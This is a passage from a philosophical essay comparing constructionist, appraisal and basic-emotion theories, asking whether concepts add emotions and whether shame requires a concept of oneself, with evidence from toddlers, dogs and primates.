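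An appraisal theorist could reply that the driver's levels of appraisal conflict, as a filmgoer's do. At the schematic level he still responds to having killed a child, even though he has consciously concluded that he did nothing wrong. This is plausible, but it weakens the link between the emotion and the judgement. If guilt can work this way, Ruth might feel guilty without believing that she was at fault. She would still need some concepts, since she couldn't feel guilty about Dan's death without understanding that he had died.

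### From 243 profiles to 729

If each of the five checks has three possible outcomes, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, or profiles, and Ruth has gone through three of them.

The table omits who caused the event. Suppose Ruth also learns that a doctor sent Dan home without examining him, and she is furious. Her anger at the doctor has the same profile as her guilt, since in both cases the death was unexpected, unpleasant and irreversible, and somebody violated a standard. A sixth check, for who or what caused the event, would distinguish them. Ellsworth lists three possible causes: oneself, someone else, or impersonal circumstances. Adding this check gives 243 × 3 = 729 profiles.

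So one new check adds 486 profiles. If every profile were a different emotion, a slightly more sophisticated mind could have far more kinds of emotion. On the theory of constructed emotion, by contrast, learning one emotion concept allows roughly one more kind.

But the checks are not independent. Events that hinder people's goals, for example, are usually unpleasant. If the checks on pleasantness and goals always agreed, the 243 profiles would shrink to 81. In *Driving the emotion process*, Scherer and Fontaine found that people's appraisals partly reflected a general distinction between good and bad. After statistically removing its influence, they could distinguish six other factors, including novelty, coping and norm violation.

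Many profiles may also belong to the same emotion. Ellsworth and Craig Smith found that five appraisals reliably distinguished 13 emotions, far fewer than 243. Some emotions don't depend on every check. For example, Scherer's predictions for contempt leave novelty and pleasantness open, so contempt can follow an event that is sudden or slow, and pleasant or unpleasant in itself. With three outcomes for each check, contempt covers at least nine profiles. Scherer (1997), in *Profiles of Emotion-antecedent Appraisal*, analysed reports from 2,921 people in 37 countries and concluded that a fairly small number of appraisal dimensions may be enough to classify the major emotions. If so, a further check could triple the number of profiles while adding few or no major emotions.

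Two profiles may feel the same even if they lead to different bodily changes. Grandjean and colleagues distinguish the brain's overall record of the changes in an episode, the part of that record that becomes conscious, and the part the person can put into words. These overlap only partly, and much of the appraisal stays unconscious, so two people could evaluate an event differently and notice no difference in how they feel. Their words are no more reliable as a guide, because Grandjean and colleagues think that labelling an experience can impoverish it.

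The count could also be too low. Allowing five outcomes for each check instead of three would raise the number of profiles from 243 to 3,125, even though people's feelings would be the same. And some emotions may not come from appraising events. Ellsworth concedes that music is a real problem for appraisal theories, because listeners agree fairly well on which pieces make them feel sad, fearful or triumphant, even though nothing has happened to them. She suggests that tempo or a crescendo may imitate the bodily part of an emotion and bring on the rest.

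The number of profiles therefore measures how many distinctions a mind can draw between situations. To find out how many emotions it can feel, researchers would also need to know which of those distinctions affect its experience.

### Emotions as judgements

According to Deigh's *Cognitivism in the Theory of Emotions* (1994), Robert Solomon and Nussbaum identified emotions with evaluative judgements. Others hold that a judgement is only one part of an emotion, along with parts such as agitation and an impulse to act. Still others think that an evaluative thought is enough for an emotion even if the person doesn't believe it, which helps explain fears that people know are groundless.

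Nussbaum defends her view in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance* by describing her mother's death. She was lecturing in Dublin when she heard that her mother was in danger after an operation. On the flight home she alternated between fear and hope, picturing her mother sometimes dead and sometimes healthy. When she reached Philadelphia, a nurse told her that her mother had died twenty minutes earlier.

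Nussbaum follows the ancient Stoics in dividing judgement into two stages. Something first appears to be so, and then the person accepts the appearance, rejects it or suspends judgement. On the plane, Nussbaum could neither accept nor reject the appearance that she had lost her mother. At the hospital she accepted it, and she argues that this acceptance was her grief.

The judgement has to include how much the person mattered. A stranger could calmly accept that Nussbaum's mother, Betty Craven, had died. But Nussbaum thinks she would have been in denial if she had told the nurses that someone she deeply loved was gone forever and that she was not at all disturbed. She adds that nobody would have doubted she was grieving if her pulse had never gone above sixty, so no particular bodily change is essential to grief.

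On Nussbaum's view, concepts could add emotions, because a mind that can make more evaluative judgements can have more of the states she calls emotions. But it is less clear whether those states feel different. *Emotions are not mere judgments* objects that Nussbaum neglects feeling. She counts some feelings, such as the feeling that life is empty without a certain person, as judgements, and regards others, such as fatigue, as inessential to emotion. If the objection is right, a list of someone's judgements may leave out part of what makes their emotional life rich.

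### Infants and antelopes

Deigh's main objection is that babies and animals have emotions but don't seem to make judgements of this kind. Philosophers often argue that an emotion must contain a thought because it is about something. Anger, for example, is directed at someone, and fear at something. Deigh replies that a mental state can be directed at something without containing a thought about it. A cat can stare at you without having any beliefs about you, and a dog can relish a bone without judging that it is pleasing.

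Deigh distinguishes sensing something from having a concept of it. Many people can hear that a note is sharp without having any concept of the half steps in a scale. To have a concept, in his view, a creature must be able to apply it to things within a system of thoughts. He therefore thinks a defender of the judgement view would be wrong to argue that an antelope fleeing from a lion must have some concept of danger because it senses danger so well. He also doubts that the antelope senses danger as such, because it would not run from a live grenade. It responds to the sights, sounds and smells of predators. Deigh suggests that primitive fear responds to what is scary, whereas "dangerous" applies to anything that threatens harm, even if it looks harmless.

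Restricting the theory to human adults doesn't solve the problem. A person at the edge of a precipice can fear falling while knowing she is safe. Although she has many beliefs, we can make sense of her fear without appealing to them.

Deigh's objection does not apply to every emotion. He grants that resentment always includes the thought that one has suffered an injustice, and that it requires moral concepts people learn from others. The claim that some emotions need concepts is therefore still defensible, but it no longer follows from a general theory of what emotions are.

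Even some apparently sophisticated emotions may have simpler forms. Hufendiek (2016), in *Embodied Emotions*, discusses Donald Davidson's view that pride is a conclusion from two premises, that anyone with a certain quality is praiseworthy and that one has that quality oneself. She cites a mother's description of her eight-month-old son, who pulled himself up on his toy box, banged on it and turned to give her a big smile. He can't have drawn Davidson's inference. He may have felt pride anyway, or only delight at his success and his mother's attention, and the smile alone doesn't show which.

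### What Nussbaum's reply costs

In *Upheavals of Thought*, Nussbaum accepts that animals have emotions, which the original Stoics denied. She keeps their idea that emotions are evaluations but does not require those evaluations to be linguistic. A creature only has to see something as important to its own well-being, and it need not be aware of doing so. When people put an animal's evaluation into words, they translate it, and the translation may be more definite than the original.

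Nussbaum's main example is Lupa, a stray dog Pitcher found under his toolshed with a litter of puppies. Someone had probably beaten her, since even years later she cringed when a man held a stick. At first she wouldn't approach food while Pitcher was in view, but after many visits she stayed near him and slowly began to wag her tail. Nussbaum interprets this as Lupa having classed him as a bad, threatening human, then changing her mind because of his gentle voice and manner.

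This is more flexible than the antelope's reaction to a lion, though Lupa might simply have learned to associate Pitcher with food. Nussbaum thinks Lupa's later attachment to him went well beyond that. But Deigh could still ask whether Lupa has a concept of a threat or is only good at detecting certain people.

Either answer weakens the argument that concepts give sophisticated minds more emotions. If seeing something as a threat doesn't require a concept, fear, love and much else don't depend on concepts. If it does, dogs already have the concepts that many emotions require, so those emotions don't depend on human sophistication. Because Nussbaum accepts that Lupa feels fear, she can't argue directly from "emotions are evaluations" to "more sophisticated minds have more emotions".

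A shorter list of emotions remains, and each needs its own argument. Nussbaum thinks that many animals lack hope, because they have no robust sense of future possibilities, and guilt, because they can't connect a past wrong with their present selves. She says the same of romantic love, compassion and some forms of shame, anger, fear and grief, which may require an understanding of time, causes, norms or another's point of view. But she thinks that apes and dogs have some of these emotions to some degree. For example, she says that a dog named Remus felt profound grief when his mother, Lupa, died.

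Nussbaum also thinks that having words for emotions changes them, because naming a feeling can sharpen vague distinctions. Sophistication can therefore add emotions in another way, but this depends on concepts of emotions themselves, which brings her closer to the constructionists.

Concepts can also take emotions away. In Deigh's account, a child who learns which things are really harmful may stop being afraid of large dogs, and may eventually stop finding them scary. Nussbaum believes that only humans wish to be free of emotion altogether, because only they come to regard needing others as shameful. Pitcher had learned as a boy to treat any sign of loss as weakness, and found it hard to express affection until he knew Lupa. She had at least as much reason to avoid attachments but had never learned to be proud of doing without them.

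## The view that concepts rework a shared set of basic feelings

On the basic-emotion view, people inherit a small set of emotions, and all their other emotions derive from it. Fear would therefore be the same kind of state in a dog and a person, no matter how little the dog understands. Concepts can still combine inherited emotions and attach them to new things. For example, someone who learns what a mortgage is can then fear missing a payment.

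Basic-emotion theorists disagree about which emotions are basic, partly because they have studied different kinds of evidence. Jaak Panksepp mainly studied the brains of rats, while the psychologist Paul Ekman mainly studied human facial expressions.

### Panksepp's seven systems

According to *Selected Principles of Pankseppian Affective Neuroscience*, Panksepp electrically stimulated rats' brains in his doctoral research to produce either an angry attack on another rat or a quiet, predatory bite at a mouse. The rats would work to turn off the current that produced the angry attack, but they would work to get more of the current that produced the quiet bite. So the two attacks seem to feel very different to the rat.

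Panksepp later proposed seven emotional systems that he thought all mammals share: SEEKING, RAGE, FEAR, LUST, CARE, PANIC and PLAY. SEEKING drives the eager pursuit of rewards, CARE the nurturing of young, and PANIC the distress of separation. He capitalizes the names to show that he means brain systems, which contribute to the everyday emotions with similar names but don't fully explain them. In *Subcortical Sources of our Cross-Species Emotional Feelings and Psychiatric Implications*, published in Emotion Researcher, he classes RAGE, FEAR and PANIC as punishing and the other four as rewarding.

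Barrett had argued that brain scans and bodily measurements do not reliably distinguish one emotion from another. Panksepp (2007), in *Neurologizing the Psychology of Affects*, agreed that the scans were inconclusive but thought they were the wrong evidence. People in a scanner have to lie still, so they can't sob or lash out, and the relevant circuits are small, slow and intertwined. Scans also show only what accompanies an emotion, whereas stimulating the brain can show what causes it.

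The current carries no information about cats or rivals, but it produces a coherent emotional response. Stimulating essentially the same regions produces rage in rats, cats and primates. In human patients, stimulation deep in the brain has caused sudden sadness, panic or laughter, depending on the site. When Panksepp had most of his own neocortex, the brain's outer layer, stimulated magnetically, he noticed at most slight changes in mood.

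Drugs provide separate evidence. Benzodiazepines reduce fear in animals but do little for separation distress, while very low doses of opioids reduce separation distress but do less for fear. This is hard to explain if fear and separation distress are the same bad feeling under different names. Panksepp also thought that several distinct feelings would help an animal survive. Hunger prompts an animal to eat before its reserves are dangerously low, but one that could only feel bad wouldn't know whether to eat, drink or hide.

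### Feeling without a readout

Panksepp thought that the same deep circuits produce both the emotional behaviour and the feeling. He rejected the view, held by many theorists, that these circuits work unconsciously and that the cortex has to detect their activity, or "read it out", before anyone feels anything. *Affective consciousness* (2005) calls the basic feelings a "gift of nature" rather than an acquired skill.

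One of his reasons is that young rats play almost normally even if surgeons removed their neocortex soon after birth. Another appears in Panksepp (2011), *Cross-Species Affective Neuroscience Decoding of the Primal Affective Experiences of Humans*. He argues that if the cortex produced emotional feelings, it should be easiest to reward or punish an animal by stimulating the cortex. In fact, the weakest currents work in the lowest brain regions. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because stimulating a lower region could trigger a feeling that the cortex produces.

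Panksepp distinguishes three levels of emotional life: inherited raw feelings, what an animal learns to attach to them, and what it thinks about them. A young rat fears the smell of a cat without having learned to, and it learns to fear the sight of a cat after one has threatened it. Lying awake worrying about a medical test is an example of the third level, where Panksepp also places everyday emotions such as hope and loneliness. He doubts that the neocortex can produce any feeling by itself, but it can dampen feelings, or prolong them when a person dwells on their causes.

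So Panksepp can accept much of what constructionists say about the influence of culture and learning, and he wrote that the two approaches "can easily coexist". But he would not accept that a rat needs the concept of fear to be afraid.

### Ekman's faces

Ekman's evidence concerns facial expressions and has little to do with brain circuits. *Basic Emotions, Complex Emotions, Machiavellian Emotions* (Griffiths, 2003) describes how Ekman worked with the Fore people of the New Guinea highlands because they had not learned European facial conventions. Ekman told them short stories, such as one about a man sitting beside his dead child and another about a man who unexpectedly meets a wild pig. He asked them to pick the man's face from photographs of actors, and they chose the faces that Westerners would call sad and afraid. American students did equally well when they watched films of Fore people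 acting out some of the same events.

This research supported a list of six basic emotions: fear, anger, disgust, sadness, joy and surprise. The match between cultures was not perfect. Prinz (2004) notes in *Gut Reactions* that the Fore associated frowning faces with stories about anger, and he thinks they may have had in mind a blend of anger and sadness.

Ekman's list also differs from Panksepp's. It omits LUST and PLAY, and it includes disgust, which Panksepp treats as a sensory reaction, like pain, rather than an emotion. Ekman later proposed fifteen basic emotions, including embarrassment, guilt, shame and pride in achievement. He requires a basic emotion to have a counterpart in other primates, so shame could qualify only if some form of it exists without distinctively human concepts. Griffiths reports that Ekman expects to find the evidence for his longer list but does not claim to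 have it already.

Critics take the conflicting lists as a sign that there are no basic emotions to find. Prinz replies that Aristotle's mistaken list of four elements is no argument against the periodic table. He suggests combining several kinds of evidence, including whether people think they could feel one emotion without another. He guesses that most people would say they could be angry without being jealous, but not jealous without being angry. If so, anger may be basic, and jealousy probably isn't.

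### Contempt as a blend

A basic-emotion theorist has to explain where emotions like jealousy come from. In Prinz's theory, every emotion is a perception of changes in the body, such as a racing heart. These changes reliably accompany certain situations, so the emotion also represents something about the world. Anger, for example, represents a demeaning offence. New emotions can arise when old ones blend or when an old one takes on a new meaning.

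Prinz thinks contempt is probably a blend of anger and disgust. Suppose a man hears that his neighbour has cheated a blind customer. He is angry and disgusted, and his body responds in both ways at once. After several such cases, his memory stores the combination as a unit, and he can feel contempt without first becoming angry and disgusted separately. The blend also acquires its own meaning. A stranger who pelts him with rotten eggs may also make him angry and disgusted, but contempt is a response to moral offences in particular.

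On this view, contempt would be a new feeling made entirely of familiar ones. Similarly, lemonade may be new to someone who has tasted lemon and sugar only separately, but nothing in it would be wholly unfamiliar.

If there are six basic emotions and we ignore their proportions, there are 2⁶ − 1 = 63 ways to feel one or more of them. A dog with the same six could in principle feel the same 63 combinations. Learning the concept of cheating could make one combination much more common, but only a seventh basic emotion could add new ones, which would raise the total to 127. Counting proportions would make the number far larger, for the dog as well as for us.

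### Jealousy as anger with a new trigger

Griffiths objected that blending cannot explain everything. Jealousy seems to involve the idea of infidelity, and no mixture of anger, sadness and disgust contains that idea. Prinz answers that a judgement can recalibrate an inherited emotion so that it responds to something new.

He compares this to a spy who coughs to tell an accomplice that the microfilm has arrived, where the cough gains a new meaning but is still a cough. Similarly, a woman who discovers that her partner has been unfaithful may become angry because of what she now believes. She comes to associate the anger with signs of infidelity, which she stores in what Prinz calls a calibration file. Later, an unfamiliar perfume on her partner's coat can set off the anger before she has formed any belief about what he has done. Because her anger has become a way of detecting infidelity, it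 now counts as jealousy as well as anger.

For Prinz, a single episode of fury about losing a job is simply anger. But if thoughts of that kind come to set off the anger reliably, he is willing to count the result as an emotion in its own right, even though English has no word for it.

Recalibration need not change how an emotion feels. Prinz gives the example of feeling dishonoured, which he thinks may be anger that responds to violations of an honour code. A man's body may be in the same state when someone insults his family as when his computer breaks down. Only the first is a case of dishonour, because of the memory file that set it off. So two people could differ in their emotional repertoires without differing in what they feel. More concepts would then bring more kinds of emotion without making experience richer in any of Birch's four senses.

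Prinz allows for some changes in feeling. People who learn to keep a straight face at a comedy may feel different from people who let themselves smile, because facial expression is part of the bodily response. Anger at a dishonour may also come to include preparations for revenge that anger at a computer lacks. In these cases, though, the feeling changes because people have acquired new bodily habits. The concept may have led to the habit, but it doesn't alter the feeling directly.

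Barlassina and Newen, who like Prinz give the body a central role, argue in *The Role of Bodily Perception in Emotion* that sophisticated emotions integrate bodily perceptions with thoughts. On their account, the thought of infidelity is part of the jealousy. Prinz denies this because different episodes of jealousy can start with different thoughts, or with only a smell. His argument shows that no particular thought has to start an episode, but it leaves open whether a person must have some thought of infidelity while jealous.

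Prinz cites an international questionnaire study by Scherer and Harald Wallbott as evidence that such emotions involve the body. In that study, 28.1% of people associated guilt with a lump in the throat, and 34.2% associated shame with a faster heartbeat. Prinz also ran an informal pilot study in which people matched a story about an unfaithful lover with angry, sad and disgusted faces. These results suggest that guilt, shame and jealousy have bodily components, but they don't show that people feel only those components when they have these emotions.

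### Griffiths's two kinds of emotion

In 1997 Griffiths proposed that the word "emotion" covers different kinds of things, which need different theories. Basic emotions are inherited and have a characteristic bodily and behavioural profile. Higher cognitive emotions, such as guilt about not going to work, depend on certain cognitive abilities and vary between cultures.

Much of the case for separating basic emotions from emotions like guilt comes from evidence that basic emotions can start independently of what people believe. In one experiment that Griffiths describes, Arne Öhman and Joaquim Soares showed people images of snakes, spiders, flowers and mushrooms too briefly for them to tell which they had seen. People with a phobia of snakes or spiders still sweated more when the image showed the animal they feared. It is hard to imagine guilt about a missed day of work starting this way.

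If Griffiths is right, research on fear in rats may reveal little about guilt in people. His proposal also supports the argument that more concepts make experience richer better than Prinz's does. A mind that acquired the concepts needed for guilt would gain a new kind of emotion, rather than a new use for sadness. But emotions with different mechanisms could still feel similar, so the guilty person might not have a new feeling.

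Prinz replies that higher cognitive emotions often behave like basic ones. Someone who realises that her suspicions were groundless may go on feeling something like jealousy for a while, because the anger that her belief set off takes longer to fade than the belief. Hufendiek also rejects a strict division between the two. She cites growing evidence that postures and expressions associated with pride, jealousy, embarrassment and shame may occur in infants and apes, which suggests that even shame could have a simpler form.

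Griffiths's own later work makes the division less sharp. In his 2003 paper, he treats complex emotional episodes as sequences that can contain basic emotions. He also suggests that basic emotions may be sensitive to social situations, and some of his evidence comes from chickens. A Golden Sebright chicken that sees a hawk shows signs of fear even when it is alone, but it gives the alarm call only if other chickens are there to hear it. Responding to a social situation evidently doesn't require human concepts, so the social character of an emotion such as embarrassment doesn't show that it depends on such concepts.

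Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, argue that some forms of fear and anger are biologically basic, although everyday categories such as "fear" and "anger" do not pick out basic emotions. On this approach, the fear of a snake underfoot could be basic even if the fear of a bad exam result is not. Whether an emotion needs concepts would then depend on the form it takes.

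### Whether the circuits are enough for feeling

Constructionists have two main replies to Panksepp. As Birch explains, they accept that some of his circuits exist but question others, especially PLAY and PANIC. Rats played without a neocortex, which suggests that play depends mainly on deeper regions, and the effects of opioids suggest that separation distress is not just fear. But neither finding shows that there is a single, dedicated circuit. Removing PLAY and PANIC from the list would not refute the basic-emotion view, though, because researchers have documented circuits for the other five.

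LeDoux raises the more serious objection that a circuit may control behaviour without producing any feeling. Panksepp answers that animals care whether the circuits are active. Rats work to turn off stimulation that makes them attack, and they would have no reason to do so if it only moved their muscles. A sceptic could say that rewards and punishments change behaviour unconsciously, but Panksepp replies that nobody has shown that they typically do so in humans. He adds that people who receive comparable stimulation report feelings that generally match the animals' behaviour. He thinks it is simpler to suppose that the circuits produce the feelings in both humans and animals than to add a further step in the cortex.

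The human reports don't settle the matter, because the patients had a working cortex and a full set of emotion concepts. A constructionist can say that the current produced a strong bodily reaction, which the patient's brain then categorized as panic. Panksepp can point to children who were born without most of their higher brain and still express joy, but these children cannot report what they feel.

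The animals' choices are better evidence that stimulation feels good or bad than that it feels like a particular emotion. Panksepp himself says that they don't show exactly what an animal feels. So the choices don't refute constructionists, who accept that animals can have affect without emotions. The drug experiments suggest that there is more than one kind of bad state, but two states with different chemistry might feel alike. Birch, who borrows from both sides in his grounded constructionism, thinks the dispute is unlikely to end while scientists know so little about how brains produce conscious experience.

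Most researchers who study animals do not share LeDoux's doubts. Young (2025), in *Do non-human animals feel emotion?*, reports that Matthew Zipple and colleagues surveyed 100 researchers in fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience and psychology. Of these, 98% ascribed emotions to most or all non-human primates, 89% to other mammals, 78% to birds and 52% to fish. Two-thirds ascribed them to at least some insects. Many of these researchers go further than Panksepp, who, according to Birch, was agnostic about animals other than mammals.

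The survey shows only what researchers believe. Their fields have no agreed definition of emotion, so some may have meant only that animals feel good or bad. Opinion has changed a great deal since the mid-twentieth century, when behaviourists held that nobody could study an animal's inner states. The 89% who now think that ignoring human-like traits in animals is a problem could be overcorrecting.

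### What changes when a mind gains a concept

Suppose a girl's father says he will take her to the zoo on Saturday, and then he doesn't. She is too young to understand promises, but she is upset because she wanted to go. The same thing happens a year later, when she knows what a promise is. Later still, she learns the concept of feeling betrayed. The three views make different predictions about her.

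| | Constructionist view | Appraisal view | Basic-emotion view |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has neither concept | She has only the emotions for which she has emotion concepts, and otherwise just feels bad | She has emotions based on simpler evaluations, such as not getting what she wanted | She can have any of the inherited emotions, including anger |
| She learns what a promise is | This alone gives her no new kind of emotion | She can now judge that her father wronged her, which may give her a new emotion | Her anger has a new trigger, and may blend with sadness more often |
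| She learns the concept of feeling betrayed | She can have a new kind of feeling | She has a name for her emotion, which may make it more definite | She has a name for her emotion, and may get better at recognising what it is made of |

The constructionist view therefore differs most from the others about the last step. It would gain support if the girl already understood promises and learning the concept of betrayal still changed what she felt. Appraisal theorists and basic-emotion theorists both expect the earlier step, coming to understand promises, to matter more. Both also predict that she will get upset about more things once she understands promises. To decide between these two views, researchers would have to find out whether being wronged feels different to her from being thwarted, in a way that no mixture of her older feelings could explain.

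## Does shame need an idea of oneself?

Shame, guilt, pride and embarrassment are self-conscious emotions, meaning they are about the person who has them. A frightened hiker can attend entirely to a bear, but an ashamed person seems to need to think about herself. If so, a mind with no concept of itself could not feel shame.

The psychologist Michael Lewis defends a demanding version of this idea. According to Zahavi (2012), in *Self, consciousness, and shame*, Lewis defines shame as an intense negative emotion that arises when someone fails by some standard, feels responsible, and believes that the failure reflects a damaged self. Zahavi imagines a scholar who has plagiarized another author and denies it at a public meeting, where a departmental enemy then produces the proof. On Lewis's account, the scholar is ashamed only if he has a concept of himself, accepts the standard he broke, holds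 himself responsible, and concludes that something is wrong with him as a person.

Responsibility is the easiest of these requirements to doubt. People can be ashamed of their parents, their skin colour or a disability, none of which they chose.

### The eyes of others

Lewis's definition doesn't mention the audience at the meeting. He thinks public failure matters to embarrassment but not to shame. The philosopher Rom Harré thinks almost the opposite, that shame arises when people realise others know about their moral wrongdoing.

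Zahavi rejects both positions. Suppose a woman says nothing while her friends agree on racist opinions she finds repellent. That evening, alone, she is deeply ashamed of her cowardice, so shame doesn't require an audience. But an audience makes a difference. In an experiment by Richard Smith and colleagues, participants read about someone who did something morally wrong, and they imagined that person feeling more shame when somebody witnessed the act than when nobody did.

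Zahavi concludes that shame takes at least two forms. In company, a person gets an outside view of herself from other people's looks, so she can feel shame before she reflects. Jean-Paul Sartre called this kind of shame "an immediate shudder". Someone who is alone has to reflect on herself to get that outside view. The demanding account therefore fits the woman at home better than the scholar at the moment of exposure.

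Shame is also closely related to other emotions, including guilt. In another of Zahavi's examples, a parent loses patience and slaps an unruly five-year-old. The parent feels guilty at once, and then notices that the head of the kindergarten has been watching. The guilt is about the slap and its effect on the child, and it may prompt an apology. The shame that follows is about being the kind of parent who hits a child, and it prompts a wish to disappear.

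Embarrassment is usually milder than shame. A loud stomach or an open fly can embarrass people without making them think less of themselves, and they may later tell it as a funny story. Zahavi thinks shame always involves a general loss of self-esteem. But the boundary is blurred, since the same event can embarrass one person and shame another.

These differences matter for the evidence, some of which is not quite about shame. A well-known pair of studies on toddlers is about embarrassment, a well-known experiment on dogs is about guilt, and much of the evidence on other animals is about submission.

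### Toddlers in front of a mirror

Lewis thinks self-conscious emotions develop in two stages. Children acquire a concept of themselves at around 18 months, and can then be embarrassed or envious. Shame and guilt come at around 36 months, once children have adopted standards and can compare their behaviour with them. According to Emotion Researcher's *The Development of Guilt as Repair in Childhood*, it is widely accepted that self-conscious emotions require self-reflection, which typically developing children have by the end of their second year.

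Lewis, Sullivan, Stanger and Weiss tested the first stage in two studies published in 1989. They secretly put rouge on children's noses and placed the children in front of a mirror. Children who touched their own noses rather than the reflection counted as recognising themselves. The researchers also put the children in situations meant to cause wariness, such as meeting a stranger, or embarrassment, such as receiving lavish compliments. The first study had 27 children between 9 and 24 months old, and the second had 44 children, all 22 months old. In both studies, self-recognition was associated with embarrassment but not with wariness.

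Age alone can't explain the second result, because the children were the same age. But some of them may have been ahead in several ways, and something other than self-recognition, such as a better understanding of other people, may have made them easier to embarrass. The result for wariness counts against the simplest version of this explanation, that the more advanced children reacted more to everything.

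The studies provide less evidence about shame. A child who touches her nose knows which body is hers, but she may have no idea of falling short of a standard. Lewis himself thinks early embarrassment involves only being exposed, without any evaluation. He dates shame later partly because of how he defines it. If shame requires a standard that the child has made her own, nothing a one-year-old does can count as shame, however ashamed she looks. Deigh, whom Zahavi cites on this point, argues that children feel shame before they have any settled conception of themselves and their aims.

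### Shame before a self-concept

According to the Center for Subjectivity Research's *Emotions Hold the Self Together*, Alexandra Zinck reverses Lewis's order. She argues that emotions about oneself begin in simpler forms, which don't require a complex understanding of other minds or a stable representation of oneself, but help children develop both.

Suppose a one-year-old throws his cup on the floor and his mother glares at him. He looks away and buries his face in the sofa. His distress is about himself in the sense that he is the target of the glare, but he needn't be able to think "she believes I was naughty". After many such moments, he may learn to see himself as she sees him. Zahavi also suspects that people first become sensitive to how others judge them and only then learn to judge themselves, though he doesn't defend this in detail.

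The boy may simply dislike angry faces. If his distress is an early form of shame, it should depend on whom his mother is angry with. Researchers could compare how he reacts when she glares at him and when she glares just as fiercely at the dog. If he hides his face only when she glares at him, that would suggest he registers himself as the target. Even then, he might be hiding because he is afraid of what she will do next rather than because he is ashamed.

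So Zinck's proposal is a plausible account of how children could acquire a concept of themselves, and it removes one reason for thinking that the concept must come first. It doesn't yet show that the early feeling is a kind of shame.

### What animals do after a fight

An ashamed person shrinks and looks down. In *What is an animal emotion?*, the primatologist Frans de Waal points out that this posture closely resembles the submission displays of other primates. He accepts that shame is more complex than submission, because it involves self-consciousness, but he thinks the underlying emotions may not be so different.

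However, displays don't reliably show what an animal feels. Low-ranking macaques bare their teeth at dominant ones in what researchers often call a fear grimace, yet they frequently stay where they are. De Waal interprets the display as fear mixed with a desire for good relations, a desire that an observer might miss by looking only at the face.

De Waal also describes how primates behave after fights. Primates scratch themselves more when they are anxious, a link that drug studies and heart-rate measurements support. Victims of an attack scratch far more than usual but return to normal after a friendly reunion with the attacker. Aggressors show signs of anxiety too, especially if the victim is a valuable partner. After attacking another animal, bonobos often go straight back to inspect and lick its wounds. De Waal thinks this comes close to regret.

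It could also be worry about losing an ally. An aggressor has more to lose when the victim is valuable, which would explain the pattern of anxiety even if the aggressor has no idea of having done wrong. Worry alone is a weaker explanation for the licking, since a worried animal might instead keep its distance. But licking the victim may help restore the relationship. De Waal doesn't claim to know what the bonobos feel, since he thinks animals' experiences are inaccessible for now. He wants researchers to study emotions without waiting for an answer about feelings.

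### The dog's guilty look

A dog may slink off to hide under the bed when its owner comes home to a chewed slipper. Scientific American's *The Guilty Looking Companion* reports that animal behaviour researchers classify such behaviour as submission or fear, though many dog owners are sure that their dogs feel guilty. Dogs and wolves use this behaviour to reduce conflict and strengthen social bonds.

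Horowitz (2009), in *Disambiguating the "guilty look"*, tested the owners' interpretation by filming 14 dogs. Each owner told their dog not to eat a treat and left the room. Horowitz varied whether the dog ate the treat and whether the owner scolded it afterwards. The dogs looked no guiltier when they had eaten the treat than when they hadn't. They looked guiltier when their owners scolded them, and scolding had a stronger effect when they had obeyed.

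This is good evidence that the look doesn't reveal a dog's knowledge of its misdeeds. A dog could still feel guilt without showing it in this way, but the evidence removes most of the support for the owners' belief. Even thousands of owners' reports of guilt would add little, because they would all rely on the same misleading look. Owners' reports of other complex emotions, such as jealousy, have a similar weakness, because the owner knows what happened and how a person would feel about it, and can easily read that feeling into the dog.

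The experiment does not rule out that the dogs felt something closer to shame than to guilt. They responded to disapproval whether or not they deserved it, much like a child who flinches when unjustly accused.

### Clark's argument from common descent

Shame may resemble submission because the two share an evolutionary origin. Clark (2009), in *Relations of homology between higher cognitive emotions and basic emotions*, argues that they are homologous, which means that they descend from the same trait in a common ancestor. Dolphins' flippers and human hands are homologous, although they do different jobs. Human and octopus eyes are not homologous, because they evolved separately, even though they do the same job. Clark is arguing against Griffiths's division of emotions into two classes, which treats emotions like shame as uniquely human.

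In the simplest case, a subordinate animal shrinks, looks away, hides or walks with bent knees merely because a higher-ranking one is nearby. This signals to the dominant animal that it need not attack. The subordinate must be able to assess its own rank, but Clark thinks this takes little cognitive ability.

Humans still respond this way to powerful people, but they have also come to use the response in two other ways. One comes from competition for prestige, in which people gain standing by being admired rather than feared. The other comes from cooperation, in which an ashamed person shows the group that she knows she has broken its rules and wants to follow them in future. These newer forms require some awareness of oneself and of other people's minds.

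Clark applies three tests that biologists use to identify homologous traits:

- **Position:** does the trait play a similar role in the larger system? Both submission and shame respond to low or threatened standing in a group.
- **Special quality:** is the resemblance too complex and distinctive to be a coincidence? Both involve the same posture and avoidance of others' eyes, along with similar hormonal changes. Animals that lose a contest for dominance have a brief rise in stress hormones, and people have an especially strong stress response when others may judge them badly.
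- **Continuity:** are there intermediate forms? Clark thinks that the emotional responses of apes and monkeys are more complex than those of rats, in line with their greater social intelligence.

Some of his best evidence is that shame makes people cower even when cowering doesn't help. A novelist who fails to win a prize has no reason to cower, because nobody is about to attack her, and cowering may only lower her standing further. It would be strange if cowering had evolved for competitions like this one, and it makes more sense as a leftover from displays of submission.

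The hormonal evidence is less distinctive, since many kinds of threat raise stress hormones and the match between shame and submission could reflect stress in general. Clark acknowledges the problem and replies that some of the effects are specific to shame. Even without this reply, the posture and the leftover display together make a good case that part of human shame comes from submission.

### Does shared descent show shared feeling?

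Even if Clark is right about descent, a cowering baboon may not feel what an ashamed person feels. Clark stresses that a complex trait can be homologous at one level and not at another. He finds the evidence clear for behaviour, expression and stress hormones, but says the neural and psychological levels are more difficult. De Waal similarly says that displays with the same origin can come to mean different things in different species.

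Inferring a shared feeling from a shared bodily response requires a theory of what feelings are. If emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, as Prinz thinks, shame and submission should feel alike to the extent that the bodily changes are the same. If Barrett is right, the same changes could belong to different emotions, or to none. LeDoux could accept everything Clark says about posture and hormones and still deny that the baboon feels anything. We therefore can't use Clark's argument to decide between these theories.

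Clark describes two ways in which shame could have evolved, which suggests a way to make progress. Submission may have turned into human shame, in which case people no longer have the older emotion separately. Or evolution may have duplicated the response, as it duplicated vertebrae, and modified the copy. Clark doesn't choose between them.

If the second is right, people have both emotions and can compare them. A junior employee might shrink when the head of the company steps into the lift, and that night feel ashamed of having betrayed a friend. Researchers could ask her how similar the two feelings are. Baboons can't make this comparison for us, so her answer would be useful evidence about them, but it would be imperfect because her human concepts may affect both feelings.

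### Being worth less to others

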